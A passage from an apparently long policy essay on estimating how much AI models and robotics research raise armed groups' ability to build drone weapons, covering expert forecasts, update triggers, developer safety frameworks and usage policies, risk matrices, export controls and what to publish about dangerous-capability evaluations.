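Uplift also depends on defences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The same AI ability multiplied the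 estimated risk by about 4.2 without these defences and by about 1.3 with them. A single number for the AI's effect would either omit one of these cases or combine them.

Adversaries adapt too, as Ukrainian units did when they turned to cable-controlled drones. An uplift estimate made before such a change may then be too high or too low. The cyberattack models mentioned above leave out improvements in defence, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. An evaluator could model such reactions, but each one adds parameters that nobody has measured. It seems better to keep the model simple, give separate estimates for weak and strong defences, and update them often.

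Estimates also cover only the scenarios that someone thought of. Jackson and colleagues say that many of the experts' models may therefore be lower bounds on total risk. A lower bound can help an evaluator compare two precautions, but it can't show that a release is safe.

The main reply to these objections is that people who avoid numbers still make the same judgements without stating them. In the drone example, someone who says "the trial found a doubling, so the danger has doubled" assumes that nothing changes between the trial and the field. On that assumption, the chance that uplift exceeds two is 50 percent, not 27. Someone who dismisses the trial as artificial assumes that none of the gain carries over. Neither gives a reason for the assumption, and a reader can't easily tell where they disagree.

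Numbers can also be proved wrong more easily than vague words. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly damage stays flat, someone will have to review the model, whereas almost any result could fit a forecast of a "significant" rise. They also found that a reviewer could catch bad figures. They secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but they tested only one expert.

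This reply convincingly defends stating numbers, but it doesn't justify relying on a single one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* itself advises against using its exact figures for decisions and suggests using them to set priorities. The order of the results may be more reliable than their size. Two evaluators might estimate the uplift from a navigation program at 1.4 and 3, yet agree that releasing the tested code would help armed groups more than releasing the paper alone. Several models that give the same order under different assumptions support that order better than one very detailed model does.

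### When to make a new estimate

An estimate of uplift goes out of date when the advance, the baseline or the defences change. The evaluator should therefore report both when they gathered the evidence and when they published the result. If a report published in December uses a March trial with an assistant from the previous autumn, its estimate applies to that assistant in March. The evaluator should also record the version of the tool, the alternatives in the baseline and the defences they assumed.

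Experts can be badly wrong about how long an estimate will stay current. Most of those surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts had in effect estimated the risk of a situation that they thought was years away but that was about to occur.

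Participants in the workshop generally agreed that changes in the evidence should trigger an update, not the calendar alone. For robotics, good triggers would include:

- a model or program passing a step that had been the bottleneck
- a free alternative that raises the baseline
- a new defence, or a common way around an old one
- a confirmed case of an actor class doing something the estimate treated as unlikely
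- a new trial whose result falls outside the predicted range.

A model's first success is a better trigger for preparing a new trial than reliable success. In Drone-Bench, models took about six months to go from passing in a single run to passing on average, and an evaluator could use that time to prepare.

To notice such changes, the evaluator needs a list of the assumptions behind the estimate, with the evidence for each and how confident they are in it. Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping this kind of record. When new information arrives, the evaluator can see which assumptions it affects without starting again.

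In the drone example, the third row of the adjustments added an assumed 0.10 to the log ratio for improvements to the assistant since the trial. Suppose a new version can do a step that the old one always failed, and the evaluator raises this figure to 0.40. The median ratio rises from 1.4 to 1.9, and the chance that uplift exceeds two rises from 27 to 47 percent. This update takes a few minutes, but it relies even more on judgement than the original estimate did, so a change this large is a good reason to pay for another trial.

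Improving a system does not always raise uplift, because an older version that becomes free for everyone becomes part of the baseline. When updating the uplift estimate, the evaluator should therefore also update the figure measured against a fixed past date.

Eliciting estimates from human experts is too slow to repeat after every release. Murray and colleagues say that one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. An AI panel could answer the same questions again within days and show whether the estimate is likely to have changed much. Lorenz and Fritz did something similar with an older study of sea-level rise, adding observations published after the original experts had finished. If the panel's answer hardly changes, the human estimate can probably be kept for a while longer.

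A fixed review date is still useful as a backstop, because some events that should trigger a review are hard to see. Armed groups don't announce that they have solved a problem, and a company may not disclose that a safeguard failed. A review every six months would catch some of what the evaluator missed, though six months may be too long for an AI assistant that changes quickly.

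## Using and publishing an estimate

An uplift estimate is useful if it could change a decision. A researcher may be wondering whether to release code, an AI company whether to block certain requests, a funder which project to support, or a government whether to require an export licence. Each of them needs a different comparison:

| Decision | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Releasing a paper, code or a trained model | Each form of release with what people can already get |
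| Adding a safeguard to an AI product | The unrestricted product with the best tool that blocked users could turn to |
| Funding research | The results of the project with what others would produce anyway, and when |
| Controlling exports | What a buyer could do with the item and what it could do with goods from elsewhere |

The timing of a release can matter as much as the size of its uplift. Suppose 50 armed groups attempt some task each year, and a release raises each group's chance of success by two percentage points. The release causes one extra success a year on average. If another laboratory would publish something equivalent six months later, withholding the release prevents only about half a success.

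The estimate will also be uncertain. In the drone-inspection example, there was a 27 percent chance that the assistant more than doubled hobbyists' success. Whether that is high enough to justify withholding the tool depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous tool would do harm H, and withholding a safe one would lose benefits worth C, withholding is better when the chance of danger is above C / (C + H). If H is nine times C, the cut-off is 10 percent and the developer should withhold the tool. If H and C are equal, the cut-off is 50 percent and the developer should release it. H is usually larger for open code than for a hosted product, because nobody can recall the code. The evaluator can estimate the chance of danger, but whoever is responsible for the decision should set H and C, because doing so involves value judgements.

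### Thresholds in AI safety frameworks

AI developers publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Developers can also sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the versions below, none of these four documents sets a threshold for conventional or autonomous weapons.

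| Framework | Misuse risks with their own threshold or category | Where other weapons might come in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons | Weapons development is one example under automated research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Nuclear and radiological risks are research topics without a threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | No specific provision |
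| EU code, July 2025 | The same as Google DeepMind | Developers must also look for other systemic risks |

Anthropic updated its policy four times between April and July 2026, and the other three organisations may also have issued newer versions, so an evaluator should check the current texts.

Anthropic comes closest to covering robotics. One of its thresholds concerns AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess and better suited to current models. Even if it also tested for weapons research, the threshold would be very high. An assistant could raise an armed group's chance of success from 1 to 20 percent without coming close to replacing a leading weapons laboratory.

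The EU code gives developers more discretion, since they could decide that help with autonomous weapons is a systemic risk. But the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, such as an army's own weapons.

A threshold is also only as effective as the commitment attached to it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, points out that Anthropic commits to maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do, but only recommends some stronger measures to the industry as a whole. A threshold for autonomous weapons could come with either a commitment by the developer or a recommendation to the industry.

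### What usage policies forbid

Usage policies cover much more than the thresholds do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from designing or testing weapons, writing targeting software, or arming drones and other autonomous platforms. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company drew on weapons misuse it had observed over the previous year.

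The new version also has rules for Claude controlling equipment that could hurt people. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it, and the machine must stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. Limits on speed, force and operating area must not depend on the model's output. These rules suit a model that controls a machine live, but seem less suited to one that writes a program beforehand, as in Drone-Bench, because the program can keep running without the model.

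Anthropic may adapt its restrictions for governments by contract if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) describes extensive use of Claude by the Pentagon, including for intelligence analysis. According to The Deep View's *Anthropic defies Pentagon over AI guardrails* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, nevertheless refused to drop the limits on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of US citizens. An evaluator estimating what a model adds for a military therefore has to look at the contract as well as the public policy.

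OpenAI's October 2025 policy bans developing, procuring and using weapons, including conventional ones. Google's general policy for its AI products, as of December 2024, bans help with terrorism and illegal activity but has no separate rule on weapons. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to pursue AI for weapons.

A rule reduces uplift only if the company can enforce it. After finding misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, which are programs that detect and block requests for help with weapons. The company expects errors because civilian and military engineering overlap so much. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 drone-programming requests are for weapons. A classifier that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest would stop 90 weapons requests and 999 legitimate ones, so about 8 percent of the blocked requests would be for weapons. Verified access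 for known engineers could reduce the number of legitimate requests blocked. Anthropic already runs such programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

The value of blocking a user also depends on whether the user can get similar help from an open model. In Anthropic's simulated test of terminal guidance, its best model succeeded in 20 percent of attempts, compared with 1.6 percent for Kimi K3, an open Chinese model. But on the easiest version of another task, Kimi K3 succeeded in 83 percent of attempts and Anthropic's best models in nearly all. A safeguard on the hosted models would therefore deny users substantial help with hard problems but much less with easy ones, and the gap between hosted and open models will shrink as open models improve.

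### Whether to add a threshold

One argument for a threshold is that it would require a company to test for the danger before releasing a model. Anthropic added its classifiers after people misused Claude. A threshold set in advance also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. A single drone does limited damage, but software that lets one person run many could allow much more.

The main argument against using a capability threshold is that the baseline is already high. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) describes how Islamic State turned consumer drones into weapons with minimal technical expertise. A model could exceed a threshold for "helping someone arm a drone" and still add almost nothing to what such a group can do.

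Companies have also generally reserved their thresholds for catastrophes. OpenAI's framework focuses on new risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most uses of a small armed drone would cause far less harm. Armies also use such drones lawfully, a complication that rarely arises with biological weapons.

Nobody has measured uplift for autonomous weapons in a trial with people, but companies could still set a threshold for it. They set biological thresholds on incomplete evidence too, and a threshold could create demand for a trial.

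These objections are convincing against a threshold for any help with armed drones. They are weaker against a narrow threshold for capabilities that piloted drones can't offer, such as letting a small group without specialist engineers run many machines that find their own targets despite jamming. The narrow threshold could work in two stages. If a model passed a harmless proxy task without human help, the company would have to run a trial with people. If the trial showed a gain above an agreed size for a named class of actor, the company would have to strengthen its safeguards. This would avoid imposing expensive restrictions based only on a simulator score, and it would still give a warning before release.

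### One score for two different risks

A research group without a safety team could use something simpler. The likelihood and severity scores that Righetti and Boulanin suggest multiplying form a three-by-three matrix:

| | Low severity (1) | Medium severity (2) | High severity (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium likelihood (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| High likelihood (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |

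People will probably misuse a popular program that makes a drone follow its owner to pester their neighbours, but the harm is usually small, so the program scores 3 × 1 = 3. Experimental code for coordinating a large fleet is unlikely to help an attacker because it is hard to get working, but the harm could be severe, so it scores 1 × 3 = 3.

The two programs have equal scores, but their expected harm differs greatly. If the first has a 50 percent yearly chance of causing one injury, its expected harm is 0.5 injuries a year. If the second has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing 500 injuries, its expected harm is five a year, ten times as much. The best responses differ too. A feature that limits how closely the drone follows people might be enough for the first program, while the developers of the second might share it only with researchers they know.

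The labels are also inconsistent. Righetti and Boulanin label a score of 3 "Medium" in the grid but "Low" in the key below it, where low risks may need no action. A score of 6 falls into both the medium and high bands of the key. A group could fix this by recording likelihood and severity separately and setting a rule for each combination.

The group could add a baseline to the matrix by scoring the project twice, once with the release and once without. But its three levels are too coarse to show most changes. If "medium" means a 10 to 30 percent chance of misuse, a release that raises the chance from 12 to 28 percent doesn't change the score.

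A group whose work gets a worrying score still has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Righetti and Boulanin list several, such as removing sensitive details, releasing the work in stages, reducing its functions, or giving access only to people who accept certain terms. An evaluator can estimate uplift for each. If publishing everything would raise hobbyists' success from 10 to 30 percent and publishing the paper alone would raise it to 11 percent, publishing only the paper avoids 19 of the 20 percentage points of uplift. Other scientists would still learn the idea, though they would find it harder to check.

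### Education, assessment, restriction and red lines

Righetti and Boulanin also propose four changes for robotics as a whole. One is for universities to teach dual-use risks within core engineering courses, because students may see a separate ethics class as unrelated to their work. This would cost little and need no international agreement, but it would influence only people who are willing to be careful.

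They also want the field to reward risk assessment. Funders could require it, and conferences could have reviewers judge it like any other contribution. Awards would be an easy start. An assessment will be much more informative if reviewers ask which class of actor it covers and what baseline it uses. Otherwise, researchers may learn to write a standard paragraph about possible misuse.

The most disputed proposal is to limit the spread of high-risk material. Preprint servers and conferences could screen papers, and code repositories could ask users to prove who they are and say what they want the code for, as gene-synthesis companies already do. Righetti and Boulanin want clear rules so that companies and governments can't use screening as an excuse to close off research. These checks make sense for a tested package with no good substitute. Applied to a navigation program that has many free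 alternatives, they would inconvenience students and hardly affect an armed group.

The same proposal includes keeping a systematic record of real misuse, which may be its most valuable idea for measurement. If the record listed the technology, user and place of each case, evaluators could begin to estimate how often released research ends up in weapons, although secret cases would still be missing.

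Finally, Righetti and Boulanin want roboticists to agree on red lines, or uses that the field rejects. Boston Dynamics already forbids customers to arm its general-purpose robots, and it joined several other companies in an open letter calling for regulation. Developers of open software could write similar terms into their licences, which would give them grounds to refuse updates or sue. Righetti and Boulanin accept that such terms may not be a strong enough legal basis for holding people to account. A company with a reputation and assets has more reason to comply than an armed group, which would probably ignore the terms. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and remain divided, so agreement will also be hard.

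### Export rules and published research

Export controls mainly cover finished goods and unpublished know-how. The EU's dual-use regulation exempts basic scientific research and any technology or software already in the public domain. The main US rules similarly exclude published information and fundamental research. Research counts as fundamental if scientists would ordinarily publish the results and have accepted no secrecy restrictions on the work.

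Both the EU and the US control exports of drones designed to fly beyond the operator's sight if they can stay up for an hour, or for half an hour if they can also handle strong gusts. Their lists of controlled robots are narrow, covering machines for places such as explosive or highly radioactive sites, so most factory and household robots need no licence under these lists. The EU can also require a licence for unlisted goods when the buyer wants them for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

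The US controls drone swarms more strictly than the EU does. Its munitions list includes drone flight-control systems with swarming capability, even if the drones only avoid collisions and stay together. The EU's dual-use list does not appear to have an equivalent entry. An American company could therefore need a military export licence for coordination software it wrote for crop surveys. The munitions rules exempt published university research, but more narrowly than the main US export rules do.

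These provisions were current in 2025. Governments revise the lists often, so an exporter in late 2026 should check them again.

Under these exemptions, a researcher may need a licence to email controlled, unpublished technology to one foreign colleague, but can generally publish the same material for everyone. In January 2025, the US government adopted a rule to control the weights of the most powerful closed AI models, with an exemption for openly published ones. In May, it announced that it would withdraw the rule. Export controls can therefore reduce uplift for a state that wants to buy finished guidance modules, but they do very little to reduce uplift from open code. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect controls on AI hardware to spread to software and algorithms. Estimating uplift for each item and buyer would let a government control fewer items.

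### Benefits and defence

Restrictions also deprive civilian users of benefits. Perlo and colleagues point out that autonomous cars already help people with limited mobility, and that robots could fill farm and factory jobs as working-age populations shrink.

Benefits, like harms, should be measured against a baseline. Suppose a new program would raise the share of missing people whom rescuers find in time from 60 to 63 percent. Over 1,000 searches a year, that is 30 more people found in time. If rescuers could get the same improvement from an older free program, delaying the new one would make almost no difference to how many people they find in time.

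The same research can also help defenders, because software that tracks a moving car from the air has much in common with software that tracks an approaching drone. Two of the 26 military systems that Simmons-Edler and colleagues list, an American laser and a Russian vehicle, are for stopping drones. DroneLife reported in November 2026 that the University of North Dakota would help the Pentagon evaluate counter-drone technology.

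Defence can change the sign of an estimate. In an invented example, a release raises attackers' success from 40 to 50 percent where nobody tries to stop them, but it also helps defenders stop 40 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, up from 20 percent. Attackers' success then falls from 32 to 30 percent at defended sites but rises by the full 10 points at undefended ones. Attackers can choose where to strike, while defenders have to equip many places, so the harm may well come before the benefit. Anthropic found that AI can give defenders an advantage in cybersecurity, but says researchers still need to find out whether it can do the same in physical security.

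### What to publish about a test

An evaluation can itself provide uplift. To test whether a model can do a task, evaluators may write software, find out why it fails and get it working. In *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, an online discussion of Drone-Bench, one participant acknowledged that evaluations are dual-use but thought it was better to know, because measuring a danger is the first step towards defending against it. Another suggested that a country that learned it was behind might try to catch up, starting a race over something nobody had been thinking about.

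Most readers need to know what the evaluators measured and how far to trust it. They don't need the means to repeat the dangerous part:

| Material | Who should get it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General design, actor class and baseline | Everyone | The figure has no clear meaning without them |
| Total scores, number of attempts and confidence intervals | Everyone | Readers can judge the size of the result and how certain it is |
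| Known limits | Everyone | Readers are less likely to apply the result too widely |
| Working control software | Trusted reviewers | An attacker could use it directly |
| Fixes for failures | Trusted reviewers | They could remove an attacker's bottleneck |

The hardest decision is whether to publish explanations of why a model failed. In *Project Pilot*, Anthropic reported that mapping was holding models back, which warned readers what to watch for without telling them how to solve the problem. In its September 2026 report on weapons-related tests, the company also described the programming methods that distinguished its best model. That detail makes the scores easier to believe, but it could also help someone who is stuck. Naming a broad category of failure would probably have been enough for most readers.

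Full publication is reasonable for some tests. *UAVBench* (2025) tested 32 language models on drone scenarios and published its data, questions and scoring scripts so that others could repeat the work. A set of questions about flight helps an attacker much less than tested flight software does. But developers may train later models on the questions, deliberately or not, which would inflate those models' scores.

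Andon Labs avoided much of that problem by keeping Drone-Bench from Anthropic. Anthropic also could not choose which runs to count. The two companies still published the results together, so they were not completely separate. Testing a hosted model also means sending it the tasks, so the evaluator needs the developer to agree not to keep them for training.

### Checking secret evidence

Withholding details makes a result harder to check. A company could exaggerate a danger to win support for rules that hurt its competitors, or play one down before releasing a product. Even an honest evaluator could miss a programming error that outsiders would have caught. Governments might then restrict research based on an estimate that no independent scientist could check.

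The usual response is to let trusted outsiders see what the public can't. Anthropic publishes its risk reports, including the August *Risk Report* (2026), with some passages removed, and aims to have independent experts review them. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request such reviews and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). But Anthropic still selects the reviewers, and the reports concentrate on its catastrophic-risk thresholds, so they might not cover a test of drone software.

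For robotics, a reviewer should be able to rerun a sample of the tests, see the failed attempts and publish a disagreement without the company's permission. The evaluator could also publish a digital fingerprint of the test files before starting. This short code reveals nothing about the files' contents but stops matching them if anyone alters them, so reviewers can later confirm that nobody changed the test after seeing the results.

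If the evaluator publishes a harmless version of the task, such as inspecting a building, other scientists can repeat it and look for errors in the method without any secret material. Reviewers would then need to check only whether the result carries over to the restricted version.
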